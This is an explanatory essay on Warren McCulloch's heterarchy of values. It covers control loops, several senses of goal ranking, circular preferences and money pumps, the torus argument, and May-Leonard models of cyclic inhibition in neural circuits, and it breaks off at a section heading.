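# Heterarchical control and circular orderings of value in neural circuits

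## What makes one goal "higher" than another in a network of control loops?

A heterarchy is an arrangement with no single top, unlike a hierarchy, in which every line of rank leads up to one member that outranks the rest. According to Arbib's *A Note on a Heterarchy of Values*, "hierarchy" first described social organisations in which an official had complete control over everyone below him in his jurisdiction. The dictionary meaning of "heterarchy" is the rule of an alien. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch gave "heterarchy" its newer sense in 1945, in *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets*. He described a small nerve circuit that chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, so that none of its goals outranks all the others.

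Whether a brain, a robot or a chemical plant has a top goal depends on what makes one goal "higher" than another. The word is used for at least four relations, and they can rank the same two goals differently.

### Control loops, inhibition and ends

A control loop is a circuit that senses a quantity, compares it with a reference value, or set point, and acts to reduce the difference. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, uses a household thermostat as its example. It is 50 °F outside and the thermostat is set to 55 °F. At six in the morning the setting jumps to 65 °F. The sensor measures a room temperature well below that, and the difference is the error. The thermostat opens the gas valve, and the furnace heats the house faster than heat leaks out through the walls and roof. The thermostat then keeps shutting the furnace off slightly above 65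 °F and relighting it slightly below, without needing any information about the weather outside.

The same chapter puts numbers on the benefit with a car's cruise control. One degree of throttle adds 10 mph, and each 1% of uphill grade takes off 5 mph, so the speed is y = 10u − 5w, where u is the throttle angle and w the grade in percent. A controller that ignores the speedometer and sets u = r/10 for a reference speed r gives y = r − 5w. With the reference at 65 mph, the car climbs a 1% hill at 60. A controller that reads the speedometer and sets u = 10(r − y) gives

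y = (100r − 5w) / 101

and the same hill now costs about 0.05 mph. The car also settles at about 64.4 mph on level ground, a little short of 65. A loop pulls towards its reference and may not quite arrive.

Strictly speaking, a control loop controls its own sensor reading. A thermostat beside a fire leaves the study cold because it senses the fire's heat. The textbook retells a story about a new employee at a nitroglycerin factory who was ordered to keep a temperature reading below 300 degrees. His supervisor found him holding the thermometer under the cold tap.

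Psychologists who apply control theory to people equate the reference with a person's goal or purpose, as *Dysregulation in level of goal and action identification across psychological disorders* does. In this usage a thermostat also has a goal, and the word doesn't imply desire or awareness. But someone sets the thermostat's reference, whereas *Beyond reward prediction errors* argues that a living organism's reference comes from within.

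An animal's control loops share one body, so they interfere with each other. Neurons deal with this partly by inhibition. A neuron either fires or stays silent, and *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) bases its logic of nerve nets on this "all-or-none" property. When a neuron fires, it can excite another neuron, making it more likely to fire, or inhibit it, making it less likely to fire. McCulloch took inhibition to be the basis of choice. If two acts are incompatible, performing one requires a complete circuit for that act and an inhibitory link from it to the circuit for the other.

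Goals also differ in why an agent pursues them. An agent seeks a terminal end for its own sake and an instrumental end because it serves another end. Both terms here describe what an agent seeks, whatever the thing is worth. Intrinsic value is the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*. The EA Forum's *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value* gives "terminal value" as another name for it, but a terminal end can lack intrinsic value. A miser, for example, seeks coins for their own sake although coins are good only for what they buy.

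### Four relations with one name

A thirsty walker is crossing a field towards a stream, and there is a hole in the path. One control loop senses how concentrated the walker's blood is and drives the search for a drink. Another senses the walker's distance from the edge of the hole and keeps it above a safe minimum. Which goal is higher, drinking or staying clear of the hole?

| Relation | X is higher than Y when | In the walker's case |
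|---|---|---|
| Choice order | an agent offered X or Y takes X | Drinking is higher: a thirsty enough walker accepts a stumble as the price of a drink |
| Override order | X can block or replace the output of Y | Clearance is higher: the edge of the hole halts the march to the stream |
| Reference-setting order | X sets or shifts the reference of Y | Neither is higher: thirst sets the walker's heading and leaves the clearance alone |
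| Means-end order | the agent seeks Y for the sake of X | Drinking is higher: the walker goes round the hole so as to reach the stream |

A walker who would accept a scraped shin for a drink can still sensibly stop short when a foot nears an edge, because the stop is brief and the walk resumes on the other side. The choice order also depends on the chooser's state. The same person might refuse the bargain on a cool morning, so any claim about a choice order has to hold conditions constant. The means-end verdict is also incomplete, since the walker presumably avoids holes to keep from getting hurt as well, and one means can serve two ends.

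Engineers choose the override order. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) defines override control as an arrangement in which several controlled quantities share one actuator, which serves only one of them at a time. A cow barn case study in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (Skogestad, 2026) shows how odd the resulting ranks can look. Running the barn's fan faster clears carbon dioxide but also cools the barn. On a cold day, the fan keeps carbon dioxide at 1,000 parts per million even as the temperature falls below its 5 °C limit, and a heater comes on at 4 °C. If the heater reaches full power and the barn still cools to 0 °C, a temperature controller takes over the fan and slows it. If carbon dioxide then climbs to 3,000 parts per million, which makes the cows sick, a second carbon dioxide controller takes over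 the fan and the barn freezes.

From lowest to highest priority, the four limits are therefore temperature at 5 °C, carbon dioxide at 1,000, temperature at 0 °C and carbon dioxide at 3,000. This ordering is linear, but if the temperature limits are grouped as "warmth" and the carbon dioxide limits as "clean air", each goal overrides the other. The ordering looks circular only when one name covers two controllers with different references, a possibility worth ruling out before claiming that any system ranks its goals in a circle.

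The reference-setting order also has a standard engineering form, cascade control, in which an outer controller's output is the set point of an inner one. In Skogestad's example of a distillation column, a composition controller sends a set point to a temperature controller, which sends one to a flow controller, which moves a valve. Some models of movement have the same structure. *How the credit assignment problems in motor control could be solved* describes one in which a neuron that responds to the angle of the elbow sets the lengths at which the biceps and triceps begin to contract, and neurons that respond to the posture of the whole arm set the elbow neuron's threshold.

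Higher loops in a cascade are usually slower. Skogestad recommends that each outer loop be between 4 and 10 times slower than the loop it commands, so that the inner loop settles before its reference changes again. (A loop's time constant measures how quickly it responds, and a simple loop covers 98.2% of the distance to a new reference in four time constants.) In a cascade of four layers with a factor of ten between neighbours, if the bottom loop controls flow with a time constant of 10 seconds, the top loop has a time constant of nearly three hours. Three loops that set each other's references in a ring cannot follow this rule, because each would have to be at least four times slower than the next, and so at least 64 times slower than itself. Such a ring may still be possible, since the factor is a rule of thumb and Skogestad allows cascades that break it and lose some of their benefits,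 but the rule suggests why a plant designer would avoid one.

The reference-setting order and the means-end order can differ, though they are easy to confuse. According to perceptual control theory, William Powers's theory of behaviour, the output of each level in a person is the reference for the level below. *The Take Control Course* illustrates this with the goal of being successful, which leads to the sub-goal of meeting deadlines, which leads to staying late at work. The two orders coincide here because the worker stays late in order to meet the deadline. They differ in a house with electric heating where a second loop protects the battery by turning the thermostat down whenever the charge runs low. The battery loop is above the heating loop in the reference-setting order, but the house isn't heated for the sake of the battery.

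McCulloch found two of the four relations in the word "hierarchy". For the means-end order, he took the word to imply that organisms live for their ends and do not value them as means to other ends, an implication he called religious. For the override order, he took it to imply "the right of each to inhibit all inferiors", which he traced to the priestly structure of the church. He then inferred both orders from a third relation, observed choice.

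### Orders, cycles and numbers

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Taller than" is transitive. A cycle is a chain of the relation that returns to its starting point. A transitive relation with no cycles is a (strict) partial order. It may leave some pairs unranked, such as two captains of equal rank under one general, while a total order ranks every pair. A hierarchy must have a single top and no cycles, but it does not have to be a total order.

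Override and reference-setting are often not transitive, even in a hierarchy. In the distillation column, the composition controller sets the temperature controller's reference, and the temperature controller sets the flow controller's, but the composition controller does not set the flow controller's reference directly. "Parent of" is not transitive either, since a person's grandparent is not their parent, but it never forms a loop, because nobody is their own ancestor. The useful test of hierarchy for such relations is whether following the links ever leads back to the start.

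Transitivity matters in its own right for choice. A circular preference is a choice of A over B, B over C and C over A under constant conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives an example with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. The buyer finds the red ball in box 1 more attractive than the one in box 2, the green ball in box 2 more attractive than the one in box 3, and the blue ball in box 3 more attractive than the one in box 1. All other comparisons between balls of the same colour are ties. The buyer therefore prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1. This cycle is possible because the ties are not transitive. The red ball in box 3 seems as good as either of the other two reds, although one of those is better than the other. Small differences can have this effect. In a series of cups of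 coffee that each differ from the next by a single grain of sugar, neighbouring cups taste alike but the first and last do not.

No assignment of numbers fits such choices. Suppose a function v gives each option a value, and the agent always takes the option with the larger value. Then:

- v(A) > v(B), because the agent takes A over B;
- v(B) > v(C), because the agent takes B over C, and so v(A) > v(C);
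- v(C) > v(A), because the agent takes C over A, which contradicts the line before.

Options share a common scale if each has a value on a single quantity and the larger value always wins. One genuine circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, rules out such a scale for those options, because v(A) > v(B) > v(C) > v(A) would make v(A) larger than itself. Conversely, *Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory* notes that a numerical measure of a person's tastes becomes possible once preferences are transitive and cover every pair. For a finite list, each option's value can be the number of others it beats.

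The philosopher Donald Davidson drew a different lesson from the same arithmetic. He argued that measuring length with numbers makes sense only if "longer than" is transitive, and that we should likewise try to interpret "preferred to" so that it is transitive. On this view, an apparent circle is a reason to redescribe the options, much as giving the barn's controllers separate names removed the circle there.

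Others accept that circular preferences can exist but consider them foolish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the best-known argument, the money pump, with a stamp collector who has circular preferences among three stamps and will pay 10 cents for each swap she prefers. After three swaps she has her original stamp and is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can begin again. The argument assumes that she will always pay for a preferred swap, but a collector who sees the pattern may stop. The argument also concerns only whether circular preferences are wise, and a nervous system could have them even if they lead to losses.

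### Two senses of heterarchy

McCulloch's heterarchy is a cycle in the choice order. Biologists and philosophers of biology have since used the word for a different structure. Bechtel and Bich (2021), in *Grounding cognition*, for example, apply it to several controllers that act on one mechanism without a common superior. Two independent controllers above one mechanism form no cycle, so all three can be ranked with numbers, with both controllers sharing the top rank of 2 and the mechanism at 1.

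An agent whose preferences among A, B and C are circular may still prefer a fourth option, D, to all three. The circle rules out a common scale, but D ranks above everything else. Evidence of a circular preference therefore counts against a common scale, but it counts against a highest good only if no option ranks above the circle.

Whether there must be a top is therefore a separate question for each of the four relations. The discussion below takes them in turn, starting with the choice order, which was the basis of McCulloch's argument.

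## What did McCulloch show in 1945?

McCulloch's 1945 paper has five pages and four drawings, and it reports no experiment. McCulloch argued from the layout of nerve circuits that an organism with only six neurons can lack a highest good. He was right that such a nervous system is possible and that no common scale fits its choices. He was wrong that its circuit cannot be drawn on a flat page without crossing lines. He also held that a single observed circle of choices refutes a common scale for values in general, but whether it does depends on what the observer has ruled out.

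### Purposes as closed circuits

McCulloch began with the reflex. The word originally meant a disturbance that starts in an organ outside the nervous system and returns to the same organ along a nerve path. When a tap below the kneecap stretches the thigh muscle, a signal runs from the muscle to the spinal cord and back, and the muscle contracts. McCulloch called such a closed circuit a drome. Part of a drome may lie outside the body. When someone reaches for a cup, the circuit runs from the eye through the brain to the hand, and light from the hand returns to the eye. He complained that later writers had ignored the external part and so failed to see that the circuit was closed. He thought a circuit must be closed for its activity to have a purpose.

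A drome is close to a control loop, but McCulloch also counted circuits that amplify a disturbance as dromes. He distinguished dromes from endromes, which reverberate entirely within the central nervous system.

Dromes would run independently without links between them, and those links must be inhibitory for the animal to choose between acts. McCulloch insisted that a scientific theory of value rest on observation, and an observer sees only which act an animal performs. He explained the order of an animal's choices by which of its circuits can override others. An animal chooses A over B because A's circuit can block B's.

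To represent a hierarchy, he drew the dromes one inside another, each dominating all those within it. One end is then chosen over all the others, another is chosen over none, and the choices are transitive. The drawing has no crossing lines, so he concluded that any hierarchy of values needs only a nerve net that fits on a plane. He equated such a hierarchy with a common scale, on which values are "magnitudes of some one kind".

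He then considered an animal that chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Drawn on a plane, its net needs one crossover, which he called a "diallel". The three inhibitory links join the dromes into a ring that cuts across all three, which he named a diadrome. He wrote that the simplest surface that can hold the net without a crossing is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. An organism with these six neurons would be "unpredictable from any theory founded on a scale of values" and too rich to have a *summum bonum*, or highest good.

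### Six neurons are enough

McCulloch put the argument more simply in *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, which he read at a New York conference in September 1952 and published in 1956. Three circuits, A, B and C, control three acts, no two of which are compatible. A inhibits B, and B inhibits C. Then either A inhibits C, which completes a hierarchy, or C inhibits A, which makes a heterarchy.

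A version in the logic of McCulloch and Pitts shows that this works. Each act has a sensing neuron, which fires when its option is present, and an acting neuron, which fires if its own sensing neuron has just fired and no inhibitory signal arrives. The act changes what the sensing neuron detects, which closes the loop. A's sensing neuron inhibits B's acting neuron, B's inhibits C's, and C's inhibits A's.

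| Options present | Sensing neurons that fire | Acting neuron that inhibition silences | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A's and B's | B's | A |
| B and C | B's and C's | C's | B |
| C and A | C's and A's | A's | C |

With all three options present, every acting neuron in this version falls silent, though other wirings behave differently.

The same six neurons can form a hierarchy. Replacing the link from C to A with one from A to C produces a preference for A over both B and C, and for B over C. McCulloch saw no reason to expect either arrangement to help an animal survive better than the other. Three links that can each point either way give eight possible nets, of which six are hierarchies and two are circles, so if growth set the directions at random, one net in four would be circular.

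No common scale of value fits these choices, because A would have to be worth more than itself. This contradiction does not depend on neurons or surfaces. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) concludes from it that heterarchy is not vagueness or a lack of organisation.

The lack of a highest good is easier to undo. Adding two neurons in a fourth loop that inhibits the other three would create a highest good and leave the circle intact.

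### The torus

McCulloch's torus comes from his way of drawing loops. When three rings lie one inside another on a flat page, with A outermost, B in the middle and C innermost, any line from C to A has to cross B. On a torus, the rings can instead go round the tube side by side, like rubber bands on an inner tube. Each ring is then next to the other two, so a line between any two need not cross the third. No ring is outermost either, which makes the torus an attractive picture of values with no highest member.

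But a line from A to C crosses B's ring just as a line from C to A does. Whether lines must cross depends on which things they join, not on the direction of the arrows. In the 1952 version, the hierarchy and the circle join the same three pairs and differ only in the direction of one arrow, so either both nets need a crossing or neither does.

Three separate loops can be drawn at the corners of a triangle, with none inside another, and each pair can be joined by a line without anything crossing. If the arrows on these lines all point the same way around the triangle, the net is circular. Reversing any one arrow makes it a hierarchy.

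The circuit can still be drawn flat, without crossing lines, when all six neurons are included. In the wiring above, each loop has one neuron that sends inhibition and one that receives it, so the neurons can sit at the corners of a hexagon. Three sides of the hexagon are the inhibitory links. The other three are the loops, each drawn as a double line because its two neurons are joined both by a nerve connection and by a return path through the body and the world.

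The nesting therefore creates the crossing, but McCulloch said the nested hierarchy has no crossings. In a flat nested drawing without crossings, a direct link can join only neighbouring rings, so A has no direct link to C. When B's option is absent, nothing then stops C's act unless A's signal can pass through one of B's neurons. If McCulloch's hierarchy lacked the direct link between A and C, his comparison with the circular net was uneven, because the circular net has one.

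Anatomy might still force a crossing. If every loop enters a flat body on one side and leaves it on the opposite side, and the links must stay inside, the three loops run in parallel strips and a link between the outer two has to cross the middle one. This again holds for a hierarchy as much as for a circle, and real nerve fibres can pass over each other in the third dimension. With five ends, a flat net cannot have a direct link between every pair, whichever way the arrows point, because five points on a plane cannot all be joined to one another without a crossing. The surface on which a net fits therefore depends on how densely its parts connect, and does not show whether the net is a hierarchy or a heterarchy.

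Von Goldammer, Paul and Newbury (2003), in *Heterarchy*, also reject the torus, but for a different reason. They trace "diallel" to a Greek term for arguing in a circle and take McCulloch to have meant a logical contradiction that unfolds in time. They argue that any walk round a graph or a torus visits its points in a definite temporal order, and that because "earlier than" is transitive, such pictures can represent only hierarchies. They also conclude that heterarchy can never be observed in physics. In the 1945 text, however, McCulloch explains diallels as "crossovers", which favours the plainer reading. The argument about time also confuses two relations. The events in the six-neuron circuit happen in a transitive order of earlier and later, while the links between its loops run in a circle.

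### The number of circles

McCulloch ended his paper with an upper limit on the number of such circles in a brain. If *d* is the number of crossings, he wrote, the largest possible number of circles is

D = 2^(√(1/4 + 2d) − 1/2) − 1

He also gave values for three to seven options, and one of them disagrees with the formula.

| Options | Crossings (d) | Circles, as printed | Circles, from the formula |
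|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 7 | 15 | 31 | 31 |

When d is 3, the square root is 2.5, the exponent is 2, and D is 3. The printed 4 looks like a slip.

The corrected numbers fit a net made from a hierarchy of *n* ends, with a direct link between every pair, by reversing only the link between the top and the bottom. Every circle goes down from the top end to the bottom end through at least one of the n − 2 ends between them, and returns by the reversed link. There are 2^(n−2) − 1 such circles, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31. The number of crossings also matches, since it equals the number of pairs that are not neighbours in the ranking, (n − 1)(n − 2)/2. All but one of the links between those pairs still point down, as they would in an ordinary hierarchy. If McCulloch counted this way, a fully linked hierarchy would have the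 same number of crossings.

McCulloch's table allows seven circles for five options, but more are possible. If five options are arranged in a ring and each beats the next two clockwise, there are five circles of three options, five of four and two of all five, or 12 in total. For a human brain of 10^10 neurons, he put the limit at 10^42,000. His formula gives closer to 10^42,600, and the true maximum is higher, but the number is still finite, which is all he wanted to show.

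### What an observer has to rule out

McCulloch wrote that experiments in aesthetics, economics and conditioned reflexes had produced circular preferences "under constant condition", and that one instance was enough to deny that values are magnitudes of one kind. The 1945 paper cites no particular experiment, but in 1952 he gave two examples. His own preferences were circular when he compared, in pairs, three rectangles divided into two, three and five equal parts. He also reported that male rats deprived of food and sex choose food over sex, sex over avoiding a shock, and avoiding a shock over food, though rats may not actually do so.

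One counterexample refutes only the claim that all of this chooser's options lie on one scale. Another animal might have a common scale, and so might the same animal for most of its other choices. The counterexample also has to be genuine, and many conditions must be held constant.

Chance is one explanation to exclude, because an animal that picks at random from each pair will choose in a circle a quarter of the time. Two of the eight possible patterns are circular. Repeating the test soon makes chance very unlikely, since random choices would give the same circle in all five of five rounds only once in 16,384 tries. In 1952, McCulloch specified that the animal must choose in a circle consistently.

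The chooser can also change between one pair of options and the next. For example, a rat that chose food when it was hungry is no longer hungry after eating. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, treat a change over time as a change in the options. If someone chooses x over y and y over z, and later chooses z over x, they count the later x as a different option from the earlier x, so the choices don't form a circle.

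An option can also change depending on what it is compared with. A person might choose staying at home over a trip to Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying at home. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, points out that staying at home makes the person a coward only when the alternative was mountaineering. "Staying at home" then names two different options. A similar worry applies to McCulloch's rectangles, because each one appears beside a different rectangle in each comparison.

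Pooling the choices of many animals can also mislead, because the pooled choices can form a circle even when each individual's ranking is orderly. In McCulloch's own example, three people sit round a table, and each prefers himself to the neighbour on his right, and that neighbour to the one on his left. In an election between any two of them, the third casts the deciding vote, so each person beats the neighbour on his right. This problem doesn't arise if all hundred rats make all three choices. It does if the figures are majorities, or if different rats faced different pairs.

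These precautions can go too far. An observer who counts every difference in time or company as a difference in the options will never find a circle, and the claim that values share a scale becomes impossible to test. Similarly, Davidson and colleagues wrote that if a preference is nothing more than a particular choice, no one can prove how a person ranks three options, because each choice may come from a momentary ranking that is rational. They preferred to treat a preference as a disposition that lasts for some time, with choices as evidence for it. Gustafsson limits redescription by counting two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them. This rule is more useful for a theory of rational choice than for a study of rats. An experimenter can instead decide beforehand what counts as the same option, present the pairs repeatedly in shuffled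 order, and see whether the circle persists.

A genuine circle of choices can arise without a circle of inhibition, although McCulloch's abstract says that the two correspond. Davidson and colleagues describe a Mr. S. who can be a full professor at $5,000 a year, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers the higher rank when the salaries differ by $500, but a difference of $1,000 outweighs rank. He therefore chooses full professor over associate, associate over assistant, and assistant over full. This one rule for comparing rank and salary produces all three choices without requiring the circuit for one job to inhibit the circuit for another. The six-neuron net is enough to produce circular choices, but the choices alone cannot show that it did.

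### A circle of terminal ends

McCulloch took each drome to set an end that the organism lives for and does not value as a means, so all the ends in his circle are terminal. In the circular net, these ends lose only their ranking.

A circle of preferences differs from a circle of means, in which a person might work in order to earn, earn in order to eat, and eat in order to work. McCulloch's rat takes food over sex, but it does not seek either for the sake of the other. His argument starts from ends sought for their own sake and denies only that one of them must be best, so it has no bearing on whether chains of means can run in a circle.

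That denial still matters for ethics. McCulloch observed in 1952 that when two goods conflict, people commonly suppose the lesser should give way to the greater. If three goods form a circle, each gives way to another, so applying the rule never leads to a final answer.

### The money pump

McCulloch wrote that circular preferences "demonstrate consistency of a higher order than had been dreamed of". Most decision theorists have instead considered them simply inconsistent, citing the money pump, the kind of trading that left the stamp collector with her original stamp and less money.

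Davidson and colleagues set out an early version and credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. In their example, Mr. S. holds an assistant professorship, and his department head knows his preferences. The head offers him a job he prefers in return for a small payment, and then does so again.

| Trade | Mr. S. gives up | Mr. S. receives | Total he has paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistant professor, $6,000 | Associate professor, $5,500 | $25 |
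| 2 | Associate professor, $5,500 | Full professor, $5,000 | $50 |
| 3 | Full professor, $5,000 | Assistant professor, $6,000 | $75 |

The original story breaks off as the head proposes the third trade. Davidson and colleagues also gave a simpler argument that involves no payments. They held that a rational chooser selects an option only if he prefers no other to it. Whichever job Mr. S. selects, he prefers another, so they concluded that he could not choose rationally. McCulloch had welcomed this lack of a top-ranked option as a kind of richness.

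The obvious way for Mr. S. to avoid losing money is to look ahead. Suppose he starts as a full professor and knows he will be offered three trades. He can exchange the full professorship for the assistant's job, then the assistant's job for the associate's, and finally the associate's job and $25 for the full professorship. He works backwards from the last offer. He would accept it, so accepting the second would eventually leave him a full professor who is $25 poorer. He would rather be an assistant professor, so he accepts the first trade, refuses the second, and pays nothing.

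Gustafsson concedes that foresight defeats this version and answers with another, the Upfront Money Pump, in which the payment comes first. Mr. S. is again a full professor, and the head makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as he accepts one:

1. Pay $25 and remain a full professor.
2. Become an associate professor.
3. Become an assistant professor.

If the third offer ever came, Mr. S. would accept it, because he prefers the assistant's salary to the full professor's rank. Refusing the second offer would therefore make him an assistant professor. He would rather be an associate, so he would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer would in turn make him an associate professor. He would rather be a full professor, even at a cost of $25, so his foresight leads him to pay to keep a job he already had.

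Mr. S. could escape by resolving at the start to refuse every offer. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) accepts that no one can exploit a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality does not require resoluteness, because it governs each action as it comes and not the whole series. The philosopher Isaac Levi rejected all arguments from a sequence of choices over time as invalid, a view that *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006) disputes. Another reply is that a full professorship one has paid to keep is worse than the same post at the same cost without that history, so Mr. S. might refuse the first offer after all. Gustafsson answers that rationality does not permit a preference between the two, and that without some such limit, redescribing outcomes could excuse any sequence of choices.

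The money pump does not refute McCulloch's remark about survival. Gustafsson says that the argument is not meant to show that circular preferences are likely to have bad effects. It concerns what rationality permits in any possible situation, however rare. Whether a circle harms an animal depends on what the animal encounters. The six-neuron organism has no money and no fourth end to pay with, but it could still lose energy. If it kept meeting the pairs in the wrong order, and each switch took some effort, it would go round the circle until it was exhausted, because it has no spare neurons for foresight.

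McCulloch was right that circular choices can be lawful, since the circular net gives the same answer to the same pair every time and its wiring diagram predicts all three answers. There is much less support for calling this consistency "higher order", because the circular net has exactly as many neurons and links as the hierarchy, and a list of three results describes its behaviour completely.

### From values to computer programs

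Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later adopted McCulloch's word "heterarchy" in a funding request to the US Defense Department's research agency, *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (1970). They explain in a footnote that they took "hierarchy vs. heterarchy" from McCulloch, who had used it "in a slightly different context". They chose it partly in his honour, but mainly because they thought it better than their own earlier "Horizontal vs. Vertical".

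Minsky and Papert used the term "heterarchical" in a very different context, that of programs for recognising objects in a picture. Earlier programs worked in fixed stages: enhance the contours, find the edges, group them into objects, identify the objects. Mistakes at each stage carried over to the next. In a heterarchical program, later stages could send requests back to earlier ones. One of their working programs began with a quick search for lines that missed some real ones but seldom proposed false ones. It then checked whether the lines enclosed regions of a reasonable shape, and where they did not, it went back and applied slower, more careful tests to those places only. Information and requests flow in a circle in this design, but it does not involve preferences.

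The new sense caught on in the laboratory. Winston (1971) titled a working paper *Heterarchy in the M.I.T. Robot*, and Minsky and Papert's *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, from the same year, listed heterarchical control among the laboratory's main subjects. Arbib cites their work as evidence that the word had become established for a structure that people might mistake for a hierarchy.

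The planned vision system, however, was a hierarchy in its override order. Minsky and Papert did not think they understood the problem well enough to let the parts of the program communicate freely, because they had not yet worked out how to share resources or decide which part was responsible for which data. They planned for a single "executive module" to give all the other modules orders, receive their results, and accept or discard their suggestions.

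## What does a circuit of circular inhibition do when every option is present at once?

McCulloch considered his options two at a time. The six-neuron net described above chooses one option from every pair, but it falls silent when all three are present, because each sensing neuron blocks another loop's act whether or not its own act goes ahead. If the acting neurons send the inhibition instead, a neuron must be firing to inhibit another. The net then stays active with all three options present, but its behavior cannot be predicted from its choices between pairs.

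### Three on-off neurons

The smallest version has one neuron for each option. A inhibits B, B inhibits C, and C inhibits A. At each time step, a neuron whose option is present fires unless the neuron that inhibits it fired on the previous step.

With only A's and B's options present, C is silent and nothing inhibits A. Within two steps A is firing and B is not, whatever the starting state. The other two pairs work the same way, so the net chooses A over B, B over C and C over A.

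With all three present, no state can last. If A fired steadily, B would be silent, so C would fire and silence A. If A were steadily silent, B would fire, C would be silent, and nothing would stop A from firing. Starting with A alone, the net passes through six states and returns to the first:

| A, B, C (1 = firing) | What changes on the next step |
|---|---|
| 100 | C starts, because B is silent |
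| 101 | A stops, because C is firing |
| 001 | B starts, because A is silent |
| 011 | C stops, because B is firing |
| 010 | A starts, because C is silent |
| 110 | B stops, because A is firing |

Each neuron fires for half the time, and each gives way to the neuron that inhibits it, so the turns run A, C, B.

Only one neuron changes at each step, so the sequence doesn't need a shared clock. Neurons that update one at a time, at irregular intervals, go through the same six states in the same order. There are two remaining states, with the neurons all silent in one and all firing in the other. If the neurons update in perfect unison, the net alternates between these two states forever, but if one neuron changes slightly before the others, the six-state sequence starts.

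The odd number of neurons matters here. A ring of four can settle, with every other neuron firing.

### Graded activity

On-off neurons have no way of inhibiting each other a little. For that, the standard model comes from ecology. In 1975 May and Leonard analysed three species that compete for the same resources, and their equations describe three control loops equally well if levels of activity replace the populations. Write *a*, *b* and *c* for the activities of the loops that serve A, B and C:

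da/dt = a(1 − a − βb − αc)

db/dt = b(1 − b − βc − αa)

dc/dt = c(1 − c − βa − αb)

A loop on its own rises to an activity of 1 and stays there. Each loop receives strong inhibition, α, from the loop that beats it and weak inhibition, β, from the loop it beats, with 0 < β < 1 < α.

The winner of each pair depends on whether each loop can grow from a trace of activity while the other is fully active. When A is at 1, a trace of activity in B changes at the rate 1 − α, which is negative, so B dies away, but when B is at 1, a trace of activity in A grows at the positive rate 1 − β. The two have no steady state in which both are active, so A always wins. By the same argument, B beats C and C beats A.

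*Heteroclinic cycling and extinction in May-Leonard models with demographic stochasticity* (Barendregt and Thomas, 2021) cites the side-blotched lizard as a natural example of this kind of circle. Aggressive orange males outcompete blue males for mates, yellow males sneak into the orange males' large territories, and blue males fend off yellow males.

The circuit has one equilibrium with all three loops active, in which each loop's activity is 1/(1 + α + β). If α + β is below 2, disturbances die out and the loops settle into a steady compromise, but if it is above 2, disturbances grow until the loops take turns. *Stability of oscillations in the spatially extended May-Leonard model* (2025) gives the same threshold.

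| | α = 1.5, β = 0.3 | α = 1.8, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Winners of the pairs | A over B, B over C, C over A | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| α + β | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Activity of each loop at balance | 0.357 | 0.303 |
| Size of each small swing around the balance, compared with the one before | 0.55 times | 2.3 times |
| Outcome with all three present | Steady compromise | Turns that keep getting longer |

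The threshold follows from the length of the turns. While A is near 1, C grows at the rate 1 − β until it takes over, and B shrinks at the rate α − 1. B comes after C, so C's turn lasts until B has regained what it lost, which it does at the rate 1 − β. C's turn is therefore (α − 1)/(1 − β) times as long as A's, and that ratio is greater than 1 exactly when α + β is greater than 2. With α = 1.8 and β = 0.5 the ratio is 1.6, so a turn of 10 time units is followed by turns of about 16, 26 and 41, and the turn ten switches after the first lasts about 1,100. The circuit approaches a path called a heteroclinic cycle, which connects the three states in which one loop has all the activity. It stays near each state for a while but never stops there for good.

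The two columns of the table show the same result for every pair but different results when all three options are present. Hofbauer and Sigmund (1989) draw the same lesson for ecology from this model. Once there are three species, knowing how each invades the others is not enough to classify what happens when they live together. McCulloch's evidence, a list of winners in pairs, is therefore compatible both with an animal that mixes its three goals steadily and with one that pursues them in turn.

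### What noise changes

For turns to keep getting longer, activity must fall to extremely low levels. By the end of a turn of 50 time units, the shrinking loop has dropped to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ of full activity. May and Leonard themselves called this behaviour biological "nonsense", since a population cannot fall below one animal.

In a population, the likely result is extinction. Barendregt and Thomas simulated three species in an environment that could hold about 30 individuals of any one of them. Two died out quickly. The first extinction breaks the circle and leaves two species to compete. The survivor is usually the one that the extinct species used to beat. If C dies out first, for example, A usually eliminates B. From an even start, each species is equally likely to die out first, so the final winner depends on chance.

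Noise has a milder effect on a neural circuit because silent neurons can start firing again. Random activity keeps each loop from sinking below a certain level, so the turns stop lengthening. A loop takes roughly ln(1/η)/(1 − β) time units to recover from a noise level η. With β = 0.5, that is about 14 units for noise of one part in a thousand and only 28 for one part in a million. Noise also makes the turns vary in length, and if α + β is below 2, it keeps setting off small swings around the compromise.

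A small constant excitation also limits how long each turn lasts. Barendregt and Thomas modelled three pools of neurons in a ring, where each neuron could become active spontaneously, and the cycling never stopped. When the pools are small and spontaneous firing is rare, the wait for the first cell in the next pool to fire takes up most of the cycle. The average cycle then lasts about 3τ/(Ωμ), where Ω is the number of cells in a pool and μ/τ is the rate at which a silent cell fires by itself. Adding cells shortens the cycle because any one of them can end the wait.

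### Winnerless competition in two molluscs

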